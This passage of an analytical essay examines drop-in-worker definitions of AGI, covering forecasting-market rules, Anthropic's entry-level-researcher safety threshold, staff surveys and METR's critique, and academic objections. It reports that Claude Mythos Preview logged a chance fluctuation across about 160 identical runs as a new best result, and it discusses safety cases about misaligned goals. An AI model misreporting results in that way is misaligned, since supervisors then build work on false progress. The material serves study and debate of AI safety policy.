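| Practical skill | Learning the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and exploring all 24 rooms, within the equivalent of 100 hours of play | Assembling a detailed scale model of a racing car from instructions written for people |

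Both questions require a single unified system. Metaculus's rules for the first exclude a set of specialised programs joined together for the purpose. In that respect, the standard is closer to an employee than the OpenAI Charter's "highly autonomous systems" is.

Neither list includes a task comparable to a week at work. The 100 hours of *Montezuma's Revenge* are a limit on practice, and a system that learned the game in ten hours would do better. The longest computer-based item in the harder list is a two-hour conversation. Only the model car requires many hours of careful work with no help beyond the instructions, and it also requires a robot. An AI could therefore do every remote job and still fail because it lacks a robot. An AI with a good robot could also pass every item but lose track of a manufacturer's accounts in the second week of the month. The 90% thresholds measure reliability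 on short questions with known answers, which is different from reliability at a job.

Metaculus's median forecast for the easier question has moved later while AI has improved. It was 18 October 2025 when the Manifold question *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* opened. By August 2025 it was April 2027, with a quarter of the probability falling before 9 January 2026. It had moved to October 2027 by October 2025 and to August 2028 by late July 2026. The forecast for the harder question has moved less. Its median was September 2032 in March 2026, according to a copy of the page kept by Longterm Wiki, and October 2032 in July.

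AI probably did not move further from general intelligence in those years, since today's models solve mathematics far harder than anything in the SAT. But the rules require a system that has trained on fewer than ten SAT exams, and laboratories train their models on much of the internet. Laboratories also have no obvious reason to enter a flagship model for a chatbot medal or to teach it an old Atari game from scratch. One trader on Manifold bet against the question because of *Montezuma's Revenge* and the rule on unified systems. The median date may now depend more on when forecasters expect somebody to run the tests than on when they expect an AI to be able to pass them.

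A public demonstration would settle Metaculus's weak question, and so would a confident, credible statement by the developers that their system meets the criteria. Brockman's "Welcome to the AGI era" does not qualify, because he made no claim about these tests. If people disagree about the result, the question's author and two AI experts he chooses in good faith decide by majority vote.

The creator of Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* worried that a rigid model that couldn't give itself new abilities might pass even the harder list. In April 2026 the market gave a 76% chance that the creator would not feel comfortable calling the winning system AGI, although only seven people had traded. Another market, Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, copies the Metaculus criteria and gave an expected year of about 2036. This may be later than the 2032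 median partly because an expected year is an average, which a few very late guesses can pull upward.

Metaculus' *What percent of U.S. remote workers will delegate complex* (2024) is a forecast of the share of US remote workers who will give AI independent tasks of more than an hour at least three times a week in 2030. The estimate was 84% when the question closed in November 2024, with 20 forecasters. An hour of independent office work is a modest requirement, but neither of the AGI lists includes it. The forecast assumes that remote workers still exist and have work to delegate, so it describes an assistant whose work is checked, or something close to that. If AI had replaced half of these workers by 2030, the percentage would cover only the remaining half and could be very high. The wording doesn't specify whether the hour is the AI's time or the time a person would need. The listed resolution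 date is 31 December 2029, the day before 2030 begins.

### Manifold: who decides, and on what

On Manifold, users write their own questions and usually judge them too. The market on Aschenbrenner's drop-in workers resolves to yes if, by late December 2027, the public knows that some company has created something that "roughly equates to" his description. Traders put this at 61% in December 2024. A system that a company uses only internally also counts. That rule makes sense if laboratories are likely to automate their own research before they sell the result. But outsiders can't examine an internal system, so a trader could lose the bet because of how a company describes its own product.

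The market's creator promised to accept Aschenbrenner's verdict if he gave one, and otherwise to use his own judgment. One trader pointed out that Aschenbrenner has a modest incentive to confirm his own prediction, and asked others how their forecasts would change if the creator simply decided for himself. One answered that his would fall from about 60% to about 50%. Another trader asked whether the market was about a general-purpose worker or a software engineer, which he thought would be much easier to build. The rules don't specify which. Khoja, in *AI and Its Consequences*, offered public bets that reuse the market's wording, including the clause about internal use, so the same ambiguities now affect bets outside Manifold.

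The creator of Manifold's *In what year will we have AGI?* tried to remove such ambiguities in advance. He based the market on the drop-in worker to avoid a result decided by a technicality, and he told people not to trade until they had asked enough questions. His answers, as of September 2025, cover cost in more detail than most definitions of AGI. An AI that is both slower and more expensive than a human doesn't count. One that is cheaper but slower, or faster but more expensive, counts if it would commonly make sense to use it instead of hiring a person. Internal systems count here too, but he said he would lean towards disbelieving a company's claims.

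He also required the AI to pass a long Turing test against expert judges. A user objected that an honest AI would admit to being an AI and therefore fail. The creator suggested that the human contestants should pretend to be AIs as well. This is a clever fix, but remote jobs such as bookkeeping don't require the ability to pass for human under expert questioning.

Another user posted a list of criteria drafted by Anthropic's Claude 3.7. Two of them concern autonomy directly. The AI would have to succeed at 90% or more of its assigned tasks, and it could need no more supervision than an average human in the same role. It would have to do this in at least three kinds of office work. The creator liked the list but wondered whether it would be enough to ask if bosses hiring for remote positions generally prefer AI to humans, setting aside preferences based on legal or public relations reasons.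 Employers would then do the judging, and they presumably wouldn't prefer an AI that made too many mistakes. But they might still prefer one that needed a lot of checking. Many owners would choose an AI that halved the cost of the monthly close, even if it needed five times as much supervision as the bookkeeper. That AI would count as a drop-in worker under the simpler test but fail the supervision criterion on Claude's list.

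An older series of markets, each on whether AGI would arrive before a given year, had nobody to resolve it after its creator deleted his account. In the comments on Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2026?*, traders argued about which rule should replace his judgement. A moderator who was betting heavily against AGI disclosed that he expected the drop-in standard to be harder to meet than a long Turing test. He leaned towards the Turing test so that nobody could accuse him of favouring his own bets. Several traders thought the Turing test useless. One argued that the laboratories were training their models not to deceive people, so the models would not pass a test of deception until a year or two after AGI had arrived. Another thought the drop-in standard too weak, because the original description of AGI included learning quickly from experience, and an AI might be able to replace a programmer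 without this ability.

The moderators settled on a compromise. According to Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2027?*, the series now follows a separate market on the year of AGI, which uses the drop-in worker as its standard. If that market resolves to no for a given year, so does the one in the series, but if it resolves to yes, the moderators will look into the details before deciding, so a drop-in worker is necessary but may not be sufficient. In May 2026 traders gave AGI a 3% chance before 2027 and, in Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2028?*, 15%. In April 2026 they gave it 29% in Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2029?*. All three figures date from before the launch of GPT-6 Astra. The 15% is far below the 61% that traders had given the drop-in worker for almost the same deadline, but the readings are 17 months apart, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the stricter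 rule.

Three copies of Claude Opus 4.6, which were trading on Manifold by themselves through a shared account, commented on the 2027 market. They wrote that they were not AGI because they lost their working memory whenever their context filled up and had to reconstruct it from notes.

Manifold's *Will AI automate all remote jobs* set the strictest condition of these markets, and traders gave it a 6% chance in July 2025. To resolve yes, AI must have fully automated every remote job that doesn't legally require a human by 1 January 2027. The systems must be on sale and in use at scale, and people must no longer be needed for any part of the work. A single exception resolves the market to no. In a later copy of the page, a trader asked Manifold what would happen if AI could do all the jobs but firms had not yet replaced everybody, perhaps because some could not afford to or their customers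 objected. The deployment rule suggests the market would resolve to no, though the title could be read either way.

The exemption for jobs that need a "legal person" makes the market's condition depend partly on licensing law. In law a company is a legal person too, but the market's notes make clear that the creator meant licensed professionals such as lawyers and doctors. Their jobs are exempt however well an AI can do them. Bookkeepers usually need no licence, so bookkeeping counts. If a legislature required a licensed human to sign every set of monthly accounts, bookkeeping would become exempt and the condition would be easier to meet, even though AI had replaced nobody.

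A market can avoid most of these disputes by resolving on a published score. Manifold's *In what year will Remote Labor Index automation rate reaches 80%?* uses a leaderboard for a benchmark of freelance projects, so nobody has to interpret an essay or guess at a company's secrets. In March 2026 its traders gave a 65% chance that the score would first reach 80% in 2027. The market had seven traders by then, compared with 187 for the drop-in worker market in December 2024.

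## The entry-level researcher as a safety threshold

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) attached safety obligations to the company's own version of the drop-in worker. It restated Anthropic's public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. It called for stronger safeguards for some models, including any that could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic", a threshold the company named AI R&D-4.

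Anthropic gave two reasons for tracking whether AI could do AI research. This ability might speed up progress until the company's methods of assessing and reducing risk could no longer keep up. It might also be an early sign that models could do other kinds of research and act with a high degree of autonomy, which would make misuse and unintended goals more dangerous.

### What counted as replacing a junior researcher

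The threshold is a drop-in definition for one job at one employer. "Entry-level" meant L4 on Anthropic's job scale, so the AI did not have to match the company's best people. "Fully" made the standard much harder to meet. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5, a report on how the company tested the model, described "a very high threshold of robust, long-horizon competence". A model that could do most of a junior researcher's short tasks would not meet it, because Anthropic required the whole job, unlike Suleyman's forecast, which was about tasks.

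Anthropic compared Opus 4.5 with an employee who had the same information and access, so it allowed the AI the onboarding that a human hire gets. It still expected the model to fall short of a junior researcher at investigating problems, communicating and collaborating, and thought the model would probably not stay coherent and guide itself over several weeks. Most of these weaknesses concern independence. The only reference to reliability is the word "robust", and Anthropic did not say how often the AI had to succeed.

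The researcher threshold sat above a checkpoint, the ability to do a wide range of software engineering tasks that take a person two to eight hours. The next threshold up was AI R&D-5, a "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling", where effective scaling is roughly the growth of what Aschenbrenner called effective compute. According to Anthropic's version history (2026), version 2.1 of the policy separated the two thresholds in March 2025 and gave more detail on the safeguards each required.

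If a model had crossed AI R&D-4, Anthropic would have had to protect it against theft to its "ASL-3" security standard, which it already applied to Opus 4.5. It would also have had to write an "affirmative case" identifying the most pressing risks from a model with misaligned goals, meaning goals its developers did not intend, and explaining how it had reduced them. When it released Opus 4.5, Anthropic promised to write such reports for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. It therefore no longer had to make difficult judgments about borderline cases, and much less depended on whether the next model could replace a junior researcher.

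### From automated tests to a staff survey

At first, Anthropic used automated tests to rule out that a model had reached the threshold. A model that fails small research tasks cannot do a researcher's job, but one that passes them may still be unable to. In one test, the model had to speed up a kernel, a small routine that does heavy computation. Anthropic estimated that an expert would need about an hour to make it 4 times faster, about eight hours to make it 200 times faster and about 40 hours to make it 300 times faster. Opus 4.5 made it 252 times faster. On another set of tests, built partly from scaled-down versions of projects that Anthropic's researchers had worked on, it scored 0.604. A score below 0.6 would have ruled the threshold out.

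Claude Opus 4.6 went further, speeding up the kernel 190-fold with the usual scaffolding and 427-fold with an experimental version, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Anthropic estimated that the second result would have taken an expert more than a working week. The company took the gap between the two results as a sign that the model was limited more by its tools than by its own ability. If so, a judgment about whether the model could replace a researcher depends on how much effort has gone into the scaffolding.

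With the tests nearly exhausted, Anthropic recruited 18 of its technical employees to assess Opus 4.5, mostly from the 30 heaviest users of Claude Code, its programming tool. Each spent more than two hours trying the model on their own research work. Anthropic had decided in advance to conclude that the model had not reached the threshold if fewer than half of them thought it could completely automate a junior researcher and their median estimate of the productivity boost was below threefold. None of the 18 thought the model could fully automate a junior researcher, although two called it a near-complete replacement, with significant caveats. The median estimate was a twofold boost.

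The survey for Opus 4.6 had 16 respondents and a different question. Anthropic asked whether, with three months of improvements to scaffolding and tools, the model had a better than 50% chance of becoming a drop-in replacement for an L4 researcher. It included people from general research and from infrastructure and maintenance because the heaviest users' work might be unusually easy to automate. Anthropic acknowledged that people who seldom use a model have less basis for judging it. This time it set no pass mark in advance, but expected a model over the threshold to get many positive answers across most or all kinds of work.

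Eleven of the 16 thought a replacement was unlikely within three months, three thought it likely, and two said it was already possible. Several of these last five had given other answers that were hard to reconcile with this, such as that the model probably couldn't handle week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic contacted all five and reported that each had been forecasting an easier or different threshold, or became more pessimistic on reflection. It therefore gave the final result as none out of 16.

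The staff's comments are more informative than the count. They thought the model lacked taste in finding simple solutions, struggled to revise its plans when it learned something new, and missed consequences of its changes that the tests did not cover. It also had trouble managing a week-long task with the usual ambiguities and weighing trade-offs according to the organisation's priorities. Several still thought it had enough "raw power" for L4 work, and it had sometimes finished a week-long L4 task in less than a day with some human handholding. These comments describe a very fast assistant whose work is checked, rather than a drop-in researcher.

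Anthropic said the case that the model had not crossed the threshold was more tenuous than for any earlier model. It described itself as in a "gray zone" and thought it highly probable that models in the near future could cross the threshold.

### METR's objections

Anthropic also used the survey in its February 2026 Risk Report to support a much larger claim. It argued that because Opus 4.6 could not readily do an entry-level researcher's job, neither it nor any weaker Anthropic model was close to automating research in any important field, and that the risk of a catastrophe from such automation was very low. METR, an outside reviewer of this argument, saw the survey questions and other unpublished material.

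METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) objected most seriously to the answer options, the lowest of which was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 employees had thought there was a 45% chance that Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in researcher within three months, they would all have had to choose that option, and Anthropic could then have reported that nobody believed the model met the threshold. METR recommended adding an option such as "<1%", or letting people enter any percentage. That would help a good deal, since a safety case needs to distinguish a 1% chance from a 45% chance.

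METR also thought the survey's framing might push answers downwards. The title was "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey" (ASL-4 is the next level of safeguards), and respondents read at the start that their answers would help to rule that level in or out. The most important question was in a table about capabilities that "we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR classed these as minor issues, along with the small sample.

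The follow-up was also lopsided, because Anthropic went back to the five people whose answers implied more risk but not to the eleven whose answers implied less. If one of the eleven had imagined a harder threshold than the real one, the follow-up would not have revealed it. METR noted that people might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than in a survey. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, but it had seen only summaries of the conversations.

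One of the five never directly answered the question after the follow-up. Anthropic had counted this person as a no and told METR that they were "clearly answering something different". METR's original review called this a significant problem with how Anthropic had presented the evidence. The accurate result was that fifteen people put the chance below 50% and one did not answer. METR removed the objection when it updated the review because it expected Anthropic to correct the report.

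Even with a better survey, the argument would have had a gap. METR pointed out that AI could greatly speed up AI research before automating all of it. If AI did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people chose the direction, progress might accelerate enormously without any researcher being fully replaced. To take an example suggested by the comments on Opus 4.6, a researcher who could get one week-long junior task out of the model each working day, by giving it some help, would have five weeks of junior work by Friday. The model would not have crossed the threshold, because she was still helping it. This is a serious weakness in a safety policy, because the danger Anthropic had described was the speed of progress, which does not depend on whether anyone's job has disappeared.

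METR also wanted an argument for treating AI research as an early proxy for research in other fields. It thought Anthropic was probably right that AI research would come first, but the report gave no evidence comparing AI research with fields such as biology or cybersecurity.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but mostly because of evidence from outside the report. It had its own evaluations of Opus 4.6, including measurements of the model's time horizon, and the public had used the model for months without any credible report that it had substantially automated a risk-relevant science. METR wrote that it would likely have disagreed if it had relied on Anthropic's original report alone. Much of the reassuring evidence accumulated only after Anthropic released the model, so it could not have informed the release decision.

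Anthropic could veto publication of the review, but it redacted nothing. METR hopes to narrow the veto in future to a right to redact sensitive information. A later version of the policy authorised Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps to oversee the company, to request external reviews. The blogger thezvi (2026) writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust had not requested one for the August 2026 report. Earlier, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi agreed with the decision to release that model but thought Anthropic's process was breaking down and was not on course to judge Opus 5 reliably.

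### The replacement: a doubled pace of progress

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February, less than three weeks after the release of Opus 4.6, and dropped the entry-level researcher as a threshold. The new threshold was whether AI could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Some readers pointed out that this could mean either doubling researchers' productivity or doubling the rate at which AI's abilities grow. Anthropic explained when it issued version 3.1 in April that it meant the second.

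Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force from 8 July, gives two ways to cross the threshold. The first is still about replacing employees, but now Anthropic's models must be able to fully replace its "entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at no more than five times a competitive cost. That is far harder than replacing one junior researcher because it includes the company's most experienced scientists. Most employers would not pay that much, though a laboratory racing its competitors might.

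The second way is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which Anthropic defines as a doubling. Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the rate it would otherwise predict, and at twice the fastest rate it has seen, without much help from AI, over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automated research, rather than more staff or computing power, accounts for much of the doubling.

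In the policy's worked example, computing power grows threefold in a normal year and algorithms become three times as efficient, so effective compute grows 3 × 3 = 9 times. Two normal years then bring 9 × 9 = 81-fold growth, and progress has doubled if a single year brings about that much. Growth of 18-fold, twice that of a normal year, would fall well short. Making every researcher twice as productive would not be enough to double progress either, because research also depends on inputs such as the chips used to run experiments.

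This answers METR's objection about acceleration, because AI that sped up research without replacing anybody could now cross the threshold. It also removes the need to decide whether an AI resembles an employee. But a doubling can be observed only after the models that caused it are already in use, and forecasting one requires a judgment much like those in the surveys.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi argued that the new threshold, which he described as a successor to AI R&D-5, was far too high to be the only one. He wanted another between the abilities of Opus 4.6 and the start of runaway progress, roughly where the entry-level researcher threshold had been. Anthropic acknowledges in version 3.4 that it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with less demanding safeguards. The gap could matter soon, since thezvi reports that Anthropic's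 roadmap anticipated automated research as early as the beginning of 2027.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic kept asking its staff whether its models could replace junior researchers. Claude Mythos Preview, a much stronger model than Opus 4.6, was the first model it evaluated under version 3. According to *Section 2*, an online summary of that part of the model's system card, one of 18 employees thought the model could already replace an entry-level research scientist or engineer. Four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on scaffolding.

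| | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff surveyed | 18, mostly heavy users | 16, from a wider range of roles | 18 |
| Thought it could already replace a junior researcher | 0, though 2 thought it came close | 2 at first | 1 |
| Thought it might after three months of scaffolding work | No figure | 3 at first, who called it likely | 4, who gave it a 50% chance |
| Result after follow-up | No figure | 0, with 1 person never answering directly | No figure |

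The first answers barely changed between the last two models, going from five of 16 (31%) to five of 18 (28%). Yet other tests showed a clear improvement. When METR and Epoch AI tried Mythos Preview on an unpublished machine learning problem, it rediscovered four of the five key insights, compared with two for Opus 4.6. Staff may have read the threshold more strictly after the earlier follow-up, or differences this small may be mostly chance. Either way, the surveys did not track the models' progress well.

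The staff still found Mythos Preview weak at managing week-long tasks, understanding priorities and verifying its work. In one example, it ran about 160 experiments with identical code and recorded a measurement about two standard deviations above the average as a new best result. Over 160 runs, luck alone would produce three or four results that good on average. If a junior researcher reported this as progress, a supervisor would need to check the claim, and one who didn't might base the next month's work on it.

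The more consequential judgment was about the pace of progress. Anthropic combined many benchmark scores into one measure of ability, using a method developed by Epoch AI, and compared how fast it grew before and after a chosen date. Growth after the date was 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast, depending on the date chosen. By this measure, the pace had at least doubled for most choices of date, but the estimates had large error bars and the comparison is not exactly the one in the policy.

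Anthropic concluded that the threshold was not crossed because it could trace the gains to advances made by human researchers. It added that the measure is backward-looking, so it reflects the models before Mythos Preview, and that a roughly fourfold gain in productivity does not make progress four times as fast. Some early claims that AI had produced large improvements also did not hold up when Anthropic investigated them. These arguments are reasonable, but they depend mostly on what caused the gains, which outsiders are poorly placed to judge. Anthropic was less confident in this conclusion than it had been for any earlier model.

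The question was easier for a later release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, from May, still assesses automated AI research but concludes that Opus 4.8 does not advance the frontier beyond the company's most capable model.

### OpenAI's intern and Anthropic's index

OpenAI used a more junior employee as its benchmark. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), it announced that by its own measurements it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defined as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the system and set the research priorities.

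Anthropic's old threshold ruled out this kind of help. It required the AI to do the whole job, including the ambiguous parts, whereas the intern is given tasks that somebody has already defined. The intern standard is closer to what staff had reported of Opus 4.6, which could finish some week-long tasks with a person's help. Help Net Security (2026) reported in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* that more than half of the agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours still needed human intervention. If 80 of every 100 such tasks succeeded, fewer than 40 would have succeeded without intervention. Intervention could mean answering one question or rescuing a failed experiment, and the difference would matter a great deal to an employer. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which sounds much closer to Anthropic's original idea.

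Anthropic's newer measure, the R&D Automation Index, does not use a job title. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work, up from below 1% in February, the month of the Opus 4.6 survey. Claude leads this work under human supervision, so a rise in the index does not mean that people have stopped checking what it does. Anthropic noted that its own models made the ratings. If they overestimate Claude's share of the work, the index is too high.

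An index like this can show gradual change that a yes-or-no threshold would miss, and this one changed a lot in six months. But it doesn't show whether Claude has replaced an entry-level researcher. An index of about 26% could mean that Claude led about a quarter of every researcher's work, in which case every researcher would still have a job to do. It could also mean that Claude led all the work of a quarter of the researchers, including the most junior. If it needed no more supervision than they had, it would then have met the threshold that Anthropic abandoned in February.

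## The case against defining AGI by replacement of an employee

Anthropic removed the reference to an entry-level researcher from its safety policy but kept a threshold that depends on replacing employees. Some critics think no definition of AGI should mention employees. One of their objections defeats any version that requires "full" automation. The others show that the definition leaves things out or that people draw the wrong conclusions from it, but they don't defeat a carefully worded version.

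### Ability and autonomy on separate scales

*Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) introduced Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI", which grade a system by performance, or how well it does a task compared with people, and by generality, or the range of tasks it does that well. The lowest grade of performance above "No AI" is "Emerging", for a system equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person. A "Competent" system reaches at least the 50th percentile of adults who have the relevant skill, an "Expert" system the 90th, and an "Exceptional" system the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone.

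A system is either narrow or general, and a general system's grade is the level it reaches on most cognitive tasks. Deep Blue was therefore Exceptional but narrow. The ChatGPT of September 2023 was general but only Emerging because, although it could write a competent short essay, it was much weaker at most other tasks.

Autonomy has its own scale, which describes how a person and an AI divide the work.

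| Autonomy level | Who does what | General AI likely to make it workable |
|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | The person does everything | None needed |
| 1. Tool | The person controls the task and hands over routine parts | None needed, since a competent narrow system will do |
| 2. Consultant | The AI does substantial work, but only when asked | Emerging |
| 3. Collaborator | The person and the AI work as equals | Competent |
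| 4. Expert | The AI leads, and the person gives guidance and feedback or does sub-tasks | Expert |
| 5. Agent | The AI is fully autonomous | Exceptional or Superhuman |

Greater ability makes higher levels of autonomy possible, but designers and users still choose among them. Morris and colleagues point out that even if fully self-driving cars were common, people would still sometimes drive, whether to learn, to take a driving test or for fun. An AI could therefore be an AGI even if everyone used it only as a consultant. A definition that requires an autonomous worker appears to mix what the AI can do with how its owner decides to use it. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* also separates the two, treating autonomy as something a developer can set for a given level of capability.

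A defender of the drop-in definition can reply that the ability to work alone is itself a capability. A good bookkeeper is still able to pay suppliers alone when the firm requires a second signature. If an AI loses track of the accounts in the second week, giving it permission to work alone will not enable it to finish the month. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), a framework for governing AI agents in a large company, has one scale for what an agent could do alone and another for what the company allows. The first informs the second but does not determine it, and a drop-in definition needs only the first.

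Morris and colleagues want definitions of AGI to concern potential rather than deployment, and they count "being capable of substituting for labor" as potential. Their objection therefore applies to definitions that require work to have been automated, but not to those that ask whether it could be. They also expect a general system to learn new tasks and to know when to ask for help, which is much of what a manager wants from an employee who works unsupervised.

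Their scales also have a weakness. Level 4, where the AI leads and a person gives guidance and feedback, closely resembles how a bookkeeper ordinarily works with a finance manager. A bookkeeper of median skill can work this way, but the table suggests that an AI would probably have to reach the 90th percentile first. People may demand more of a machine before they trust it, but percentiles on separate tasks may also be a poor guide to whether a worker can manage alone. An AI could do every step of the monthly close better than most bookkeepers and still forget in the third week what it had agreed with a supplier in the first.

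This objection shows that the drop-in definition is incomplete. The definition should specify how independently an AI can work, regardless of how much independence its owner allows.

### A definition based on the mind

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, took work out of the definition altogether. For them, an AI counts as AGI if its mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They based their list of abilities on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from more than a century of statistical work on ability tests. It has ten parts, each worth 10% of the total:

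- general knowledge
- reading and writing
- mathematics
- reasoning about unfamiliar problems
- working memory
- storing new long-term memories
- retrieving what is in memory
- vision
- hearing
- speed

Evaluators adapt the tests that psychologists give to people. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5 earned full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but zero for storing new memories. (Much stronger models have come out since.)

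Hendrycks and colleagues use a separate term, "Replacement AI", for an AI that does almost all tasks better and more cheaply than people and so makes human labour economically obsolete. The term covers physical work, and such an AI could arrive before or after AGI. They also warn that their score does not directly predict automation. Google DeepMind has moved towards a similar approach. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a list of human cognitive abilities that an AGI should be able to match.

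One argument for separating AGI from the replacement of employees is that economic value is a poor sign of general intelligence. The iPhone has generated billions of dollars without being intelligent. This is a good argument against defining AGI by profit, as OpenAI and Microsoft have reportedly considered doing, with a threshold of $100 billion. But it doesn't count against the drop-in worker definition, because an iPhone can't do an employee's job.

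An AI could meet either definition without meeting the other. GPT-5 lost two percentage points on rhythm and musical judgment, which bookkeepers rarely need, so an AI could fill many remote jobs and still score below 100%. Conversely, Hendrycks and colleagues note that a system could score 90% overall with zero for storing memories, and would then have a kind of "amnesia". One of their sample memory tasks is to format a balance sheet to match a standard discussed earlier in the week, and a human bookkeeper who could never do that would not keep the job for long.

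A more substantial disagreement concerns workarounds. Aschenbrenner proposed onboarding an AI by putting the firm's documents and messages into a very long context. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "capability contortion", in which a strong working memory compensates for missing long-term memory. They think it is expensive and will fail on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. If they are right, a trial in a real job would expose the weakness anyway, but if they are wrong, a machine could do everything its employer asked and still not count as AGI under their definition. The employment standard therefore seems the better test here, although a failure at work gives engineers less idea of what to fix.

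The cognitive definition also leaves unclear whether AGI must act independently. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of AGI definitions, notes that the definition does not state whether answering prompts well is enough. A well-educated adult can also decide what to do next without being prompted.

Hendrycks and colleagues offer an alternative to the drop-in definition but do not refute it. They make a good case for using different names for a humanlike range of abilities and the replacement of workers, but which of the two should be called AGI is mostly a matter of terminology.

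### Whether crossing the threshold would matter

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AGI, however defined, does not mark an important event. In AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone*, they contrast it with the atomic bomb, whose builders knew at once that it worked and which soon changed world politics. They expect AGI to be neither immediately recognisable nor quick to have such effects. The Berkman Klein Center (2025), where both hold affiliations, summarised their view as holding that meaningful effects depend on long-term diffusion through the economy.

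Critics of this definition argue that AI affects the economy only when organisations use it, which requires useful products, trained staff, reorganised work, and suitable laws and norms. Electricity, computers and the internet each took decades to spread in this way. Narayanan's slides, *AI as Normal Technology*, divide the process into invention, product development, early adoption and adaptation. Language models were an invention, AI code editors are a product built on it, and individuals who make simple apps are early adopters. People and institutions adapt only later. If this is right, a firm would learn almost nothing about what to do next from an announcement of AGI.

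Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that anybody could verify an announcement that AGI had been achieved. They think an AI that met the definition in OpenAI's Charter would be "unquestionably impactful". But whether an AI outperforms people at their jobs depends partly on how society uses it, so they call it a "category error" to look for the answer by testing a system alone in a laboratory. For example, they argue that an AI cannot do a medical researcher's job, however capable it is, because society should not and will not let AI systems run large experiments on people. They are "extremely skeptical" that there will be drop-in replacements that let a firm skip careful evaluation and integration.

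The best reply starts from Aschenbrenner's claim that a firm already has a place for a worker. It has managers, passwords, training and unfinished tasks, so the more an AI resembles an employee, the less the firm has to rebuild. A capable AI could also do some of the rebuilding, such as writing the software that connects it to the bank, which electricity could not do for factories. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a response to Narayanan and Kapoor, accepts that their policy conclusions may be correct but calls their view of AI as merely a new tool "deeply wrong".

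The reply is only partly convincing, because a human hire also brings advantages that the firm never notices. A bookkeeper has qualifications and references, and can be sued or sacked. The finance manager knows roughly what mistakes bookkeepers make, but would have to learn those of an AI from scratch. Improving the AI would not change the law on who is responsible for a false tax return.

The charge of a category error is too strong, however. A six-month trial in fifty firms could show whether an AI can do a bookkeeper's job, even though a laboratory test can't, just as doctors can find out whether a drug works before everybody takes it. Narayanan and Kapoor write that until AI has spread everywhere, we won't know whether it could automate real work even in theory. That is fairly plausible for a standard that covers all remote jobs, which would need trials in hundreds of occupations, but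 much less plausible for a single job. Their medical example concerns permission, and a ban on AI-run experiments would leave the AI's ability unknown rather than show that it has none.

In a later guide to their thesis, AI as Normal Technology, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect slow effects even if abilities keep improving rapidly. They therefore advise readers not to become more sympathetic to their view when a new model disappoints, or less so after a breakthrough. This makes their claim hard to test by looking at models, since the relevant evidence is about adoption. But they also plan to develop their agent leaderboard to give early warning when agents cross thresholds for transformative effects in particular fields, thresholds they consider "necessary but not always sufficient" for impact. A defender of the drop-in worker definition could accept such thresholds as a description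 of that worker, applied to one occupation at a time.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument shows that the arrival of AGI would not imply that the economy is about to be transformed. AGI can still be defined by employment, provided the definition covers which work can be automated and not when firms will automate it. A threshold can also be useful for action, since crossing Anthropic's old one would have triggered safety obligations. Narayanan and Kapoor do have a point about that threshold, because they had warned that AI might be able to improve itself well before or well after it met a definition of AGI. METR later raised a similar objection about acceleration.

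### A poor thing to aim at

In *The Turing Trap* (2022), the economist Erik Brynjolfsson objects to making the human worker the target for AI. He distinguishes automation, in which a machine does what a person already does, from augmentation, in which it enables people to do something new. He traces the ambition to automate back through Nilsson, who wrote that real human-level AI would imply that machines could do most paid tasks. Brynjolfsson thinks this ambition attracts researchers partly because it is convenient, since humans already show that a task is possible and nobody has to think of a new one.

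To show the problem with aiming to replace workers, Brynjolfsson imagines that Daedalus, the craftsman of Greek legend, had built machines that did all the work of his time, such as herding sheep, making pots, repairing carts and bleeding the sick. The Greeks would have had unlimited leisure, but their health and living standards would have stayed far below ours, because most of the value created since then comes from goods and services that did not exist at the time. He cites an estimate that 60% of people now work in occupations that did not exist in 1940.

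In "The Turing Trap," Erik Brynjolfsson also warns that workers replaced by machines could lose political power. When a machine makes a worker more productive, she remains indispensable and can bargain for a share of the gain. He argues that median wages have grown more than tenfold since 1820 largely because most innovations worked this way. If machines replace workers, the gains go to the machines' owners, and those who lose their jobs may also lose the power to change this, which is the trap of the title. He thinks the US tax code makes the problem worse, since in 2021 the top federal rate was 37% on wages and 20% on long-term capital gains.

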